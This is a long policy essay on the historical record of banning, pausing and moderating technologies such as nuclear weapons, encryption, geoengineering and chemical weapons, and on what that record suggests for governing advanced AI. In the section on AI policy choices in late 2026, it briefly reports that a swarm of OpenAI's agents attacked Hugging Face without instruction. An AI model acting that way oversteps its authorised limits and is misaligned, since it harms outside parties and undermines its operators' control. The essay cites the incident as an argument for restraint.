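# Banning or moderating powerful technologies: the historical evidence and what it implies for advanced AI

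## What counts as a ban, a limit and a norm

Societies have long restrained powerful technologies by law, treaty and custom. Most governments have outlawed chemical weapons, operators of nuclear power stations need a licence, and biologists have more than once suspended their own experiments. Since 2023 researchers, company heads and legislators have argued over which of these methods suits advanced artificial intelligence (AI), drawing heavily on the history of earlier technologies.

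Some writers argue that people can steer a powerful technology but cannot forbid it for long. Kevin Kelly, in *The Futility of Prohibition*, looked for every large-scale ban of the past 1,000 years, found about 40, and concluded that prohibitions "are in effect postponements". Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* cites railways, aviation and recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) as technologies that needed regulation, and holds that the most successful approaches combine clear government standards with procedures that keep costs low. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most capable models, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, argues that the United States and China fear falling behind each other too much to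 sustain a pause.

The other camp answers that some bans have worked and that competition undermines attempts to steer a technology. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords, cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of the world's nations have ratified. Hunt adds that AI companies speed ahead because their competitors do. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists technologies that she guesses are valuable but that people have drastically slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering.

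### Four kinds of restraint

Some of this disagreement comes from vocabulary. Kelly counts a severe tax, or a law that confines an invention to narrow purposes, as a form of prohibition, but many of his opponents would call these regulation. Hunt uses "moratorium" and "prohibition" for the same demand.

A *prohibition*, or ban, is a rule that forbids people to develop, own or use a technology and has no expiry date. A *moratorium*, or pause, is a temporary halt that ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the RAND Corporation, makes the same distinction and sorts moratoria by who imposes them: a legislature, another part of government, or the scientists themselves. In the 1970s, for example, geneticists halted certain recombinant DNA experiments until they had agreed on safety rules.

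*Moderation* limits who may develop or use a technology, how, or how fast, without forbidding it. It includes caps, licences, audits, voluntary agreements and professional codes. Limits on AI often apply only to models above a *compute threshold*, a set number of training operations. A *norm* is a shared expectation about conduct that reputation and peer pressure uphold, whether or not the law also requires it. Grace gives the example of human genetic manipulation. She says it could make a country more competitive, yet hardly any country pursues it, and to her knowledge countries never explicitly agreed to abstain.

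These categories overlap in practice. In October 2025 a group of scientists and public figures called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. The prohibition would last until scientists agree that development can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it. By the definitions above, this is a conditional moratorium, but it would have the same effect as a ban if the conditions were never met.

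Rules also differ in how much they cover. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would restrict research that materially advances AI towards superintelligence, including work on more efficient chips. It would permit and encourage research on particular applications such as medical diagnosis. A person can therefore favour a ban on one kind of AI and light regulation of the rest. Scope also affects feasibility. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes broad bans on AI as unlikely to succeed, but says states could prohibit specific military applications if the terms suited their interests and they could check compliance.

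Nuclear explosives fall under several of these restraints at once. The non-proliferation treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear powers and forbids its other members to own the weapons. A treaty of 1963 forbids tests in the air, in space and under water but allows them underground. States signed a complete test ban in 1996, but it has never come into force. Exporters of nuclear material have coordinated limits on its sale since 1974, which is moderation. The nuclear powers have accepted no general ban on use in war, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon against an enemy since 1945. Some scholars credit a norm and others the fear of retaliation. Vermeer counts ten states that have acquired the weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled them. The restraint on ownership has therefore partly failed while the restraint on use has held, so whether the nuclear ban worked depends on which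 activity is meant.

### Dual use, substitutes and verification

A technology has *dual use* when it serves both civilian and military purposes, or both beneficial and harmful ones. Persuasion's essay gives the example of an AI system that could help design either a deadly virus or its vaccine, so a ban aimed at the virus might also prevent the vaccine. Vermeer, who has military applications in mind, uses the term more narrowly, counting nuclear technology, encryption and AI as dual-use but not recombinant DNA.

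People give up a technology more readily when they have a *substitute*, another product or method that gives most of the same benefit. A refrigerator maker will drop one coolant without much protest if another cools as well for a similar price. The argument for banning superintelligence relies on the same idea. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for the ban, wants development to continue on other AI for defence and economic competitiveness. How much people would lose under a ban depends heavily on whether these other systems would deliver most of what they hope to gain from superintelligence, which is an open question.

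*Verification* is how each party to an agreement checks that the others comply. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, describes an ideal check as one that costs nothing and reveals only whether a state complies. Real inspections reveal more, since an inspector who counts missiles also learns where they are. A government may prefer an arms race to giving a rival that information.

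Two properties of a technology determine how severe this problem is. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. The more alike they look, the more inspectors need to see. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more inspectors would learn about other activities. AI's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and the technology is widely integrated. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that software is intangible and changes fast. However, states have often made arms agreements without formal verification. Outside the nuclear field, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major arms agreements since the Second World War that required it, and one of those, on conventional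 forces in Europe, has since lapsed.

### Four tests of success

Authors who disagree about whether a ban worked are often applying different tests to it. Four are in common use:

1. Disappearance: did people stop making and using the technology altogether?
2. Delay: did the technology arrive or spread later than it otherwise would have?
3. Reduced use: did fewer people use it, or use it less often?
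4. Better outcome: did the world end up better off than it would have been without the rule?

One policy can pass some of these tests and fail others. For about two decades from the late 1970s, the US government treated strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can read them, as a munition and restricted its export. Vermeer concludes that the controls very probably limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, which is a success by the test of reduced use. But encryption did not disappear, and the determined users who most worried the security agencies still obtained it. Vermeer judges the outcome more harshly still, because American software firms seem to have lost market share and standards that allowed deliberately weak encryption left security holes that engineers were still finding in 2023.

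Kelly is pessimistic about bans mostly because he argues that nobody can eliminate a technology by banning it. He accepts that a ban can delay one, and notes that the Amish find the delay useful enough. He also concedes that it is much harder to determine whether bans work while they last than how long they last. So a reader could accept his whole survey and still think many of the bans in it worthwhile.

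The outcome test is the one that matters, because delay and disappearance are only means to an end. Grace reports that the US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of vaccines against the bacterium strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, when, by her figure, strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The rule delayed the trials and may have led to a great many deaths, though nobody can know that an earlier vaccine would have worked. Conversely, a ban that collapses after ten years has done some good if people used that time to make the technology safer.

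It is also the hardest test to apply, because nobody can observe the world without the rule. Historians often use old forecasts as a stand-in, but the forecasts may be wrong. President Kennedy predicted that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and the gap between his figure and the actual ten may reflect his pessimism rather than the success of non-proliferation. Policies also had side effects. Vermeer thinks that Atoms for Peace, the American programme to share civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up the spread of weapons while also producing much of the system that now restrains them. He declines to give a verdict on the Internet. Governments could have kept more control over it in the early years, when its design was easier to change, but nobody could see then which risks mattered, and by the time they could, changes had become hard to make. This is the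 Collingridge dilemma, named after the scholar who described it in 1980, and it applies to most decisions about new technology.

### The choice over AI in late 2026

The question has become pressing because legislators and company heads now face two rival policies. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom that would prohibit superintelligence. In the same month, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the development of frontier models, the most capable at any time, while training continued. This would give companies time to make the models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it. He gave two reasons for acting now: AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without being instructed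 to. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds a third reason, that governments that permit a catastrophically dangerous system may lose the ability to restrain AI later. Amodei believes delay can be enough, because one or two extra years, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. Miotti holds that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction and that only a worldwide ban would.

### What each kind of evidence can show

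Surveys of past bans show roughly how often restraint has lasted, and they can correct the impression that it never has. Their totals depend on what the compiler counts as a ban and which cases left a record. Kelly's chart of how long bans last includes only bans that have ended, so it leaves out any still in force, however old. Technologies that researchers dropped early, before there was anything to forbid, are even easier to miss.

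*Case histories* can show how a restraint came about, who resisted it and where it broke down. A single lasting ban also refutes the claim that bans never last. But a case history seldom separates the effect of the rule from other causes. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* cites the halt in new American nuclear power plants, from 1978 to 2023, as a case in which bans or heavy regulation stopped one industry while the rest of society moved on. Rising construction costs and slower growth in demand for electricity are rival explanations, and one country's history is not enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

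*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI has uses across the economy, that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the research. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, warn against approaches that have already failed, and make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. She accepts that copying a nuclear policy would require the close resemblance that critics say is missing.

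*Statistical studies* estimate an average effect across many treaties or firms, which guards against picking convenient examples. Their main weakness is self-selection. Governments tend to sign treaties they already intend to obey, and careful firms are more likely to join safety schemes, so the agreement may have caused little of its members' good conduct. There are also too few bans on very powerful technologies for a useful sample, so researchers study more modest agreements and hope the findings apply to these bans too.

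*Formal models* show what follows from stated assumptions about rivals and their incentives, and can reveal possibilities that intuition misses. In one model that Hatz describes, spending on safety can raise the total risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. This proves that the effect can occur under the model's assumptions, but not that real companies fit those assumptions.

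*Laboratory experiments* are better at establishing cause because the experimenter randomly assigns people to play with or without a rule, so any consistent difference between the groups must come from the rule. But the players are usually volunteers who risk small sums for an hour or so. Governments and companies have far more at stake, answer to voters or investors, and deal with the same rivals for decades.

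*The record of AI companies and governments* needs no analogy, since it concerns AI itself. But it is short, much of it comes from the companies' own reports, and AI has changed a great deal over the period it covers. In 2023 an open letter asked developers to pause training the largest models, and Vermeer notes that even many of its signatories ignored it. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. If he is right, the letter's failure is poor evidence about how a pause would fare in 2026.

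## Surveys of past bans and abandoned technologies

Several writers have tried to list the technologies that societies have banned, delayed or given up. Their lists support different conclusions, largely because each writer looked for a different kind of case.

### How long bans last

In *The Futility of Prohibition*, Kelly counted something as a large-scale prohibition only if it was "an official injunction against a specific technology" imposed by a whole culture, religious group or nation. He excluded personal choices and the rules of small localities. He found such bans on inventions including crossbows, cars, bathtubs, blood transfusions and the internet.

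Kelly takes the low total of about 40 cases as a sign that people adopt new technology by default. He also argues that bans are hard to enforce and last little longer than an accepted technology takes to become obsolete. The longest bans date from an era when technology changed over centuries. Ming China banned exploration ships for three centuries, and Italy banned silk reeling for 200 years. Products now become obsolete within a few years, and Kelly thinks that bans have become shorter too. National bans are also hard to sustain because a technology that one country forbids will thrive in another and later return. Bans that protect an old trade, such as the French ban on machine-made cotton cloth, can succeed for a while but often make the eventual change harder.

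His evidence that bans are getting shorter is a chart of each ban's length against the year it began. The chart omits bans still in force, so a recent ban can appear on it only if it was short. Suppose, for example, that two bans begin in each of six years, that one of each pair lasts 20 years and the other 200, and that somebody draws the chart in 2000.

| Both bans begin | Short ban ends | Long ban ends | Average length on the chart |
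|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1520 | 1700 | 110 years |
| 1600 | 1620 | 1800 | 110 years |
| 1700 | 1720 | 1900 | 110 years |
| 1850 | 1870 | 2050 (left out) | 20 years |
| 1900 | 1920 | 2100 (left out) | 20 years |
| 1950 | 1970 | 2150 (left out) | 20 years |

The average on the chart falls from 110 years to 20, although bans in this invented world never became shorter. Statisticians correct for this by keeping unfinished cases in the data and treating each one's duration so far as a minimum. Applied to the table, this method correctly shows that half the bans end after 20 years and the rest after 200.

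Kelly may still be right that modern bans are shorter, but his chart cannot establish it. His explanation also weakens the case for bans less than he supposes. If a ban lasts until the product is obsolete, people go without the product for as long as they would have wanted it. Such a ban succeeds by the test of reduced use, unless a newer version that does the same harm has replaced the product.

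Such a chart would omit some restraints that have already lasted a long time. AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI may develop, lists several that have held for around 50 years and continue, and notes that nobody has exploded a larger bomb than one tested in 1961. But it looked for restraints that had held, so its list has the opposite bias. It also accepts that 50-year cases help somewhat in judging whether a pause could last a century, but very little in judging whether one could last 1,000 years.

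### Technologies that nobody built

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, lists technologies that people delayed or abandoned, often without an official ban. It groups the long delays under six causes.

Some of these delays involved no restraint. People had woven cloth for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, apparently because nobody had noticed the opportunity. Early choices about computer hardware may have drawn money away from neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for decades. In the United States, electric cars sold as well as petrol cars in the 1900s, then lost ground partly because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine. Bureaucratic infighting slowed India's nuclear weapons programme. Legal uncertainty kept English investors away from mechanised sawmills for centuries, because many people wrongly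 believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The remaining cause is a government decision, for which Maas's example is a ban on firearms in Japan.

He also lists technologies that people considered and then deliberately gave up. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it was never built. A Soviet committee ended OGAS, an early national computer network. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered never produced a weapon. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military research agency, dropped a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think", though AI research continued elsewhere.

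Maas argues that cases of restraint are easy to forget because people remember new weapons and broken treaties better than machines that were never built, which leave little record, if any. When people remember such a machine, they tend to assume that it would never have worked, and that governments would otherwise have raced to build it. He concludes that we probably underestimate how often restraint occurs, and that its record is better than people at the time often expected.

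This is a good reason to distrust a low count, but it does not establish a higher one. Historians may also have forgotten many attempts at restraint that failed quickly. Estimating a success rate would require a list of all serious attempts, compiled regardless of outcome, and neither Kelly nor Maas has one.

The causes are uncertain as well. Maas admits that cost or doubts about feasibility explain some cases and that only a few seem to reflect real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion. He credits treaties with ending the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. But according to a history cited in Charlie Harrison's later essay on protest, the American military stopped its rain-making operation over Vietnam in 1972, two days after a journalist exposed it. The treaty against such methods opened for signature only in 1977, so it cannot have ended that operation, though it may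 have prevented a revival.

Maas is cautious about applying this history to AI. States and companies found it easier to abandon a technology when it would take a long time to develop, its benefits were uncertain and the intermediate stages were unprofitable. It also helped if a single institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. He judged these conditions absent or weaker for AI, and thought AI also lacked many of the features that had made joint bans on weapons possible. He wrote in 2022, before most people had used an AI chatbot. Public hostility may have grown since then, but the intermediate stages of AI development have also become far more profitable.

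### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Both camps cite Japan's supposed ban on guns, but they differ on how long it lasted. Kelly says a century, while Maas says 250 years, which is nearly the whole period of rule by the Tokugawa shoguns (1603 to 1868).

Noel Perrin, a professor of English, did much to make the story famous. He argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that Japan had mastered firearms in the sixteenth century and then gone back to the sword. Historians of Japan have largely abandoned this account. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes a countryside where guns were common and farmers used them to drive off or kill animals that raided their crops. The shoguns regulated who could make and keep guns, and regional lords kept them for their troops. Demand for new military weapons fell mainly because the country was at peace for more than two centuries.

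On this reading, Japan never had a general ban, so the case no longer counts as one of Kelly's longest prohibitions or as Maas's example of a technology that a government suppressed. Japan still had a long period of moderation, but under unusually favourable conditions, with no major war at home and very limited contact with foreign powers. Its rulers rearmed quickly when Western warships arrived in the 1850s.

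### How much value people have given up

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for cases in which someone seemed to have a strong incentive to pursue a technology but held back because of harms that would fall mostly on others. Such cases, which the group calls "resisted technological temptations", would be counterexamples to the sceptics' frequent reply that societies abandon only what they never much wanted. He studied geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials.

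AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) examines a form of geoengineering, the idea of spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. It estimates the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country acting alone would gain far less, on the order of $10 billion a year.

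Opponents stopped the work at an early stage. Until 2006, a taboo kept all but one or two papers a year out of the scientific journals. The editor of a climate journal then broke the taboo, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 a year. But outdoor experiments remained blocked. Most climate scientists opposed them, so government agencies rarely funded them, and environmental groups campaigned against the few that reached the planning stage. Governments then declined to use the untested method.

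Some small-scale work has gone ahead despite the restraint. Harrison notes that an American start-up released a few grams of sulphur per balloon flight in Mexico in 2022, and that a British researcher ran trials in secret with equipment worth less than $1,000. Neither effort was large enough to teach scientists much. The restraint also depends more on opinion and funding than on law. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) describes the European Union's approach to governing these techniques as mixed.

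A second study titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) covers nuclear power, where restraint varied by country. France gets 70% of its electricity from reactors. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl accident, and closed its four plants by 1990. In Germany, a local protest at Wyhl grew into a national movement and a political party, and the government chose to close the country's reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011. American opponents never won a national ban, but regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction, and reactors started in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those started in the 1960s. Heninger is unsure whether activists intended this result or whether the regulator had no reason to care if anyone built plants.

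His estimate of the American loss assumes that a fifth of the country's electricity use, which totals about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, moves from coal to nuclear power, and that better regulation makes nuclear power $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. This would save $16 billion a year (800 million megawatt-hours times $20), and cleaner air would prevent about 20,000 early deaths. The result depends heavily on replacing coal. If nuclear power instead replaced natural gas, which by 2022 generated twice as much American electricity as coal did, the direct saving would almost disappear and the number of deaths avoided would fall to about 2,000. The German figures are firmer because economists have studied the closures themselves. Shutting half the reactors cost about $3.4 billion a year in operating expenses and climate damage and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year, while the reductions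 in waste and accident risk were worth $0.2 billion.

Even long-standing restraints can weaken when demand rises. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) argues that the push to supply AI with electricity is now undermining nuclear regulation.

In a human challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect volunteers in order to test a vaccine faster. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that the world lost $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives by not using such trials early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The obstacle was the system of ethics boards that a 1974 American law created. These boards have approved dozens of challenge trials for diseases such as malaria and cholera, and AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* reports that 38,000 people offered to take part in one for Covid-19. Yet the first Covid-19 challenge trial took place only after companies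 had tested several vaccines in the ordinary way. Heninger blames the boards' incentives, because people will condemn a board if a volunteer dies, but hardly anyone notices when it rejects a trial that would have saved lives.

Others dispute how much harm was done by delaying Covid-19 challenge trials. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that early challenge trials would have brought vaccines forward by one to eight months. Undark's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19* quotes scientists who doubt that such trials were needed. The virus was so common that ordinary trials could enrol 30,000 to 40,000 people per vaccine, while one published challenge study had only 36 participants, all young and healthy.

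AI Impacts' own summary, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, acknowledges a more general weakness in these figures. A technology may be worth trillions to the world but little to anyone able to build it. No company could charge for a cooler planet, and a vaccine maker would not have earned much more by finishing two months early. The real incentive may therefore have been nearer $10 billion than $1 trillion. The group expects AI companies to keep more of the value they create, which would give them stronger reasons to resist restraint.

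It nevertheless argues that one lesson carries over to AI. Rules held where breaking them would have been shameful as well as illegal. For example, no drug company infected volunteers without permission, however much time that might have saved. But occasional breaches of such a norm are tolerable only when each adds little to the total danger, as one extra nuclear power station does. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, a norm that worked as well as the one on nuclear safety would not be enough.

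### Cases chosen for their likeness to AI

*Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) took up the question "Have We Ever Said No?" from *The Coming Wave*, a book by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman. Suleyman looked mainly at general-purpose technologies, such as printing and electricity, which lead to many other inventions and spread through the whole economy. He found that rulers in Turkey, Japan and China had resisted some of these technologies but that all had eventually relented.

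Harrison thinks this is the wrong comparison. Individual tinkerers developed many of those technologies, whereas a few very large companies build frontier AI amid rivalry between states. He therefore looked for cases that resembled AI in who was developing the technology, what they stood to gain and why others objected, and kept only those in which protest might have made a difference. His six case studies cover geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, coolants that damage the ozone layer, and genetically modified crops.

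For each case, he estimated how much protest had raised the chance of the outcome. An advisory committee suspended a Harvard geoengineering test in Sweden about a month after environmental groups and the indigenous Saami Council objected, and he estimates that protest made this 30 to 60 percentage points more likely. His estimate for Germany's exit from nuclear power is 10 to 30 points. These ranges are personal judgments. He spent only two to four hours on most cases, says he may have missed important facts, and discloses that he has joined AI protests. He also sought out cases in which protest might have worked, so they can't be used to estimate how often protest works.

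His most useful example is probably genetically modified crops. Powerful companies backed them and stood to make large profits, and no disaster had turned people against them. Even so, European opinion shifted within about three years, and by 1999 governments had in effect stopped approving new varieties. Europe now grows 0.05% of the world's total. This is good evidence that the public can defeat a rich industry. It also fits Kelly's point about geography, since farmers elsewhere still grow these crops. Europeans gave up little, because ordinary crops were a ready substitute.

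Harrison was encouraged that AI companies were then smaller and spent less on lobbying than the oil industry, but that comparison is less reassuring now. He also noticed that both geoengineering projects that protesters helped stop belonged to universities, which are more sensitive to criticism than companies with large investments to protect. By his reasoning, the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when universities did more of the research.

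In a study for RAND, Vermeer compared fewer technologies in more depth. He chose nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering because influential people had already proposed them as models for governing AI and because they differ from one another. He asked which of four features each one had.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
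| Safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

He concludes that if dangerous AI needs costly equipment that inspectors can track, governments could borrow from the nuclear system, including an international agency. If AI proves nearly harmless, they could leave standards to private bodies, as they did with the Internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, he recommends that researchers agree on common rules with the help of trusted institutions, as biologists did. He warns against copying the export controls on encryption, because officials could not contain software and mathematical knowledge.

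He thinks a moratorium on AI is unlikely to succeed until people agree on the risks, although a serious accident could produce that agreement. The reasoning is plausible, but four cases are too few to separate the effects of four features. Encryption is his only example without physical assets, and controlling it also put the government in conflict with its own software industry, so either fact could explain why the controls failed.

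### The missing precedent

None of these surveys contains a lasting worldwide ban on a technology that was still unbuilt, promised enormous profits to its makers and had uses across the whole economy, though each of those conditions has a precedent. States have banned some things in advance, such as military bases on the Moon and nuclear weapons on the seabed, but they had little use for either. Europe restrained the profitable genetically modified crop industry, but only in one region and after the crops were on sale elsewhere. Geoengineering comes closest, since opponents have held it back almost everywhere before anyone has used it, but it has a single purpose and nobody could have made a fortune from it.

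Advocates of restraint can partly answer this objection by pointing to how long past delays lasted. Harrison replies that even if every useful technology eventually spreads, that can take a long time. Suleyman himself writes that the Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, almost three centuries after Gutenberg. A ban on superintelligence alone would also have a narrower target than a ban on AI. But companies work toward superintelligence with the same chips and much of the same research that they use for products already on sale, so a narrow ban could still be expensive.

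AI Impacts questions whether AI's expected profits set it apart as clearly as sceptics claim. In 1973 the American government's atomic energy agency forecast that reactors would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. Despite such expert forecasts, officials and voters allowed regulation to stifle the industry. Legislators hear similar promises about many inventions and cannot easily tell which to believe. That argument is stronger for systems that nobody has yet built than for the AI that companies already sell, because legislators can see how much revenue existing products earn.

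## Weapons banned outright: chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines

A government that gives up a weapon may later have to fight an enemy that kept it, so restraint is hard to sustain under arms treaties. Nearly every state has renounced both chemical and biological weapons. Both are dual-use, since much of the equipment in a pesticide plant could make nerve agents and a vaccine factory could grow anthrax. But only the chemical ban has inspectors, which makes the two useful to compare. The landmine treaty also has no inspectors, and the largest military powers never joined it.

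### Gas warfare before the 1993 convention

Governments first banned gas weapons before anyone had built an effective one. At The Hague in 1899, the main European powers promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The American delegate, Alfred Mahan, refused, partly because he thought it was too early to condemn a weapon that nobody had properly tested.

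Both sides broke the promise in the First World War. On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened almost 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the French lines. Germany's defenders argued that the declaration covered only projectiles, not cylinders. This loophole probably made little difference, since both sides were soon firing gas shells, which the declaration plainly covered. Gas killed about 90,000 people, roughly 1% of the war's military dead.

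The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but let states keep making and storing them. Many governments reserved the right to retaliate with such weapons, which reduced the protocol to a promise not to use them first. Italy broke that promise in Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Japan, which had signed but not ratified the protocol, used gas in China. During the Second World War, the main European powers all held large stocks but never used them on any significant scale against one another in battle. The Nazi state did, however, murder millions of civilians with gas.

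### Why armies held back

Fear of retaliation best fits the decisions not to use gas in the Second World War. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider gassing Germany and dismissed moral objections as absurd. They advised against it, largely because Germany could respond with gas of its own. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its leaders wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too. Large gas attacks have also tended to be against people who could do little in response, such as the Ethiopians and, in the 1980s, Saddam Hussein's Iranian and Iraqi Kurdish victims. Fear of retaliation explains less well why American forces did not use gas in the Pacific in 1945, when Japan had little means of responding.

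Others think gas was never a very useful weapon. Its effect depends on the weather, masks blunt it, and an advancing army must cross the ground it has poisoned. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro argued in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) that restraint depended on what each service had trained for. Few armies had included gas in their plans, whereas the German navy had prepared for submarine attacks on merchant ships and soon ignored the rules against them. But leaders in the 1930s took gas seriously. Britain handed out about 38 million masks because it expected bombers to gas its cities.

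Richard Price argued in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that chemical weapons are subject to a moral taboo. People condemned many new weapons as barbaric, including firearms and submarines, and later accepted them, but they never accepted gas. Price doubts that low usefulness can explain this, because armies normally keep improving weapons that work badly at first. Governments do seem to treat gas differently. When Syrian forces fired nerve gas into Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013, the United States came close to military action, although conventional weapons had already killed far more Syrians.

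Fear of retaliation can explain why two states with chemical weapons don't use them, but not why they would then destroy the weapons that made retaliation possible. Explaining the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention requires either the taboo against gas or its low military value, especially to states that by then had nuclear weapons to deter a chemical attack.

### How the chemical ban works

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. It forbids members to develop, make, store, transfer or use chemical weapons and requires them to destroy any they have. Because many poisons also have peaceful uses, the treaty defines a weapon by its purpose, so members need not amend it to cover new poisons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) explains that any toxic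 chemical counts as a weapon if somebody uses it to kill or harm people, whether it was made in a laboratory or came from a natural source such as a frog. The treaty allows police to use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare.

Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention declares its weapons, the plants that made them and the civilian sites that handle certain chemicals, and inspectors visit to check whether the declaration is accurate. They carried out over 5,500 inspections between April 1997 and June 2014, according to the American Chemical Society, which describes routine visits as cooperative. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) reports 154 industry inspections by October, out of 200 planned for the year.

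Routine visits will not find a plant that a government has left off its list. To find such plants, the convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of another's territory at about 12 hours' notice (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The accused state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection. Yet no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. An accuser might expose its intelligence sources, and would lose face if the inspectors found nothing.

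OPCW (2023) announced in July that members had destroyed every chemical weapon they had declared, 72,304 tonnes in all. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Milestone along the way to disarmament* reports that eight states had declared stocks and that Germany spent more than €350 million helping to destroy other countries' weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* puts Russia's stockpile at roughly 40,000 tonnes and America's at nearly 30,000. The United States took 26 years to destroy its stockpile, although the original deadline was ten.

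These totals include only what governments declared. AFP's *US destroys its last chemical weapons* (2023) listed Myanmar, Iran, Russia and Syria as treaty members suspected of hiding stocks. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan had not joined the treaty.

### Violations in Syria and since

Syria joined the convention in 2013, weeks after the Ghouta attack and under threat of American air strikes. It declared weapons at 26 locations and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but kept others. Since 2014, inspectors have raised 26 problems with its declaration, 19 of which were still open in March 2026, and they suspect that more than 100 other locations were involved in the programme. OPCW investigators also found that government forces continued to use gas. In their fifth report, they found reasonable grounds to believe that a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on caves at Kafr Zeita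 in 2016, injuring 35 people.

The response was slow and mild. Russia protected Syria with vetoes in the UN Security Council, as Wasil and colleagues note. The other members of the convention did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. No member had received that penalty before, according to the Associated Press article *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

The obstruction ended only after rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024. The new government opened undeclared sites, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced that dozens of chemical bombs and rockets had been found. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomed the destruction of 42 munitions in August and the return of Syria's rights. The inspectors had trouble even with a willing government. When they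 arrived at a base near Aleppo in January 2026 to examine 75 suspicious cylinders, officials said the cylinders were gone and they did not know where. The next day the Syrian authorities said the cylinders had left the base in December and had reportedly ended up at a local scrapyard.

Russia is now a harder problem, because it can veto Security Council action and no change of government is in sight. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain blamed Russia for a nerve-agent attack on British soil in 2018 and for poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Britain said the norm against chemical weapons was under the greatest pressure since the convention was signed.

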